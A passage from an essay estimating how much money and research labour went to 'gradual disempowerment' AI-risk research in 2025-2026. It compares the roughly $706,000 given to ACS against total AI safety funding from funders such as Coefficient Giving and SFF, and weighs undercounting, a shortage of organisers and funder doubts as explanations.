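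Gradual disempowerment isn't on the list. The review covers technical work and leaves out policy, strategy and indirect risks. It thanks Kulveit and Nora Ammann, among others, for their help, so the omission wasn't due to ignorance of the topic. The nearest entry covers attempts to align AI-assisted institutions and economic or cultural systems, as well as single AI models. It has 5 to 10 FTEs and includes Richard Ngo, who gave a keynote in Vancouver, and the AI Objectives Institute, one of Deger Turan's employers. Some of this work would be useful to people studying gradual disempowerment, but adding its 5 to 10 FTEs to the table would be a mistake.

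The latest funding estimate comes from the Manifund digest. Its rows add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. These figures exclude most government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Coefficient Giving's grants make up $409 million of the 2025 figure. Its public database lists $324 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from a broader fund for global catastrophic risks, and some of that $85 million may have gone to work outside AI. But the database also omits some very large grants. The figure of half a billion dollars is therefore about right, but its second digit is unreliable.

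The 2026 figure is much less certain. It includes the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving plans to spend on all catastrophic risks, and $100 million for Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, that also covers other interests, including animal welfare. Another $250 million is for the OpenAI Foundation, which has not yet published a list of its AI grants. Money that passes through two funders can also be counted twice. Estimates changed quickly during the year, too. In July an earlier edition, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), put Lightcone Commons' first round at about $20 million, less than half the later figure. It also said that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had long been in the field.

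ACS's $706,000 was about 0.12 per cent of the 2025 total, but 2.4 per cent of what SFF gave to AI in its 2025 round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the round's recipients by their recent work and estimates that $29.4 million went to AI. If every funder had given gradual disempowerment the same share as SFF did, it would have received about $13.6 million. ACS could hardly have spent that much, and in 2025 there was no similar group to receive the rest.

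### Work that grant lists miss

The count may be too low because it leaves out some funding, most clearly university salaries. The Czech research register lists *Position*, the conference version of the paper, so the university's core funding may have paid for some of Kulveit's work without any grant that mentions it. The University of Toronto certainly paid Duvenaud.

Some private grants are also missing from public data. Coefficient Giving's public database doesn't include its $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, announced in July 2026, so it could also be missing much smaller grants, such as a few hundred thousand dollars for work on gradual disempowerment. Company budgets are even less visible. Google DeepMind, for example, could employ three people on post-AGI politics and never publish what they cost.

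But for the subject to have received even 1 per cent of AI safety funding in 2025, this count would have to be missing another $5 million, about seven times the ACS recommendation. That would pay for more than thirty researchers at $150,000 each, who would be hard to miss in a field whose workshops are always looking for speakers. The attendee in San Diego who said that these questions weren't anyone's job would probably have met some of them. Labour is probably undercounted more than money, because a professor can change subject without telling a funder.

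### Too few proposals to fund

Funders depend on the applications they get and the people they find, and Duvenaud's remark that the subject was not very "shovel-ready" suggests that good applications were rare. The closest thing to a test is the simulation of an extra $5 million or $15 million in Survival and Flourishing Fund grants, in which a project under Epistea, probably ACS, received a small part of the money.

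If that project was ACS, a lack of money did limit the group. But its share would have been 1.0 to 1.3 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent of the actual round, so the evaluators thought most additional money would do more good elsewhere. The simulation covers only groups that applied, so it can't show whether evaluators would have supported a second research group on the subject. None of the other recipients in 2025 had gradual disempowerment as a stated main interest. Even this evidence is uncertain, because Epistea also hosts two smaller projects that received money in the same round.

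Gradual disempowerment research seems to have been short of experienced people to turn ideas into budgets, find institutions to receive the money and supervise newcomers. Kulveit, Douglas, Duvenaud and Krueger did most of this work while also doing the research. There were plenty of applicants and ideas. Over 1,000 people applied for the Cape Town fellowship, where gradual disempowerment was the first of three named subjects, and Douglas had published a list of projects he didn't have time to do.

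That suggests a shortage of organisers more than of good questions. A funder could help by paying for a research manager or a second group. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving began looking for founders of new AI safety organisations, with $200,000 to $2 million for those at the earliest stage. It automatically rejects ideas unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so a founder would have to argue that a slow loss of influence is a catastrophe, as applicants to its governance call did.

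### Doubts about what research could achieve

Funders may have understood the problem and concluded that research wouldn't help. 80,000 Hours, which advises people but doesn't fund them, says gradual disempowerment may have no good solution. Open Philanthropy warned applicants in 2025 that theories of agency had attracted more interest than their usefulness justified, which would have discouraged anyone proposing Kulveit's mathematics. Nine of SFF's twelve evaluators together contributed only $17,000 to the ACS recommendation.

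No funder is known to have published a judgement on gradual disempowerment research as a whole. The nine evaluators may have left ACS to the other three, and Open Philanthropy's warning doesn't apply to a study of tax revenue. In their 2026 calls, Longview asked for research on governments that stop depending on their citizens and the GTR fund listed gradual effects among its subjects, which suggests growing interest.

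The lack of open applications may explain gradual disempowerment's low funding as much as funders' doubts do. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work, the Astralis Foundation takes no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic doesn't reply to most proposals. Manifund expects these three to give $450 million in 2026. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research. These funders employ former researchers from established fields such as interpretability, but they are unlikely to employ any from gradual disempowerment, which has fewer than five FTEs, so it could receive nothing from them without anyone there having rejected it.

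Data on rejected applications would help show whether funders doubted the research or received too few proposals. A shortage would be the probable explanation if they received only two proposals on gradual disempowerment in 2025, but not if they turned down twenty good ones. Grantmaking.ai, a small funder within Manifund, reports supporting 33 of 581 applications in its first round, but Manifund's account does not sort them by subject. SFF names the groups it recommends but not those it declines.
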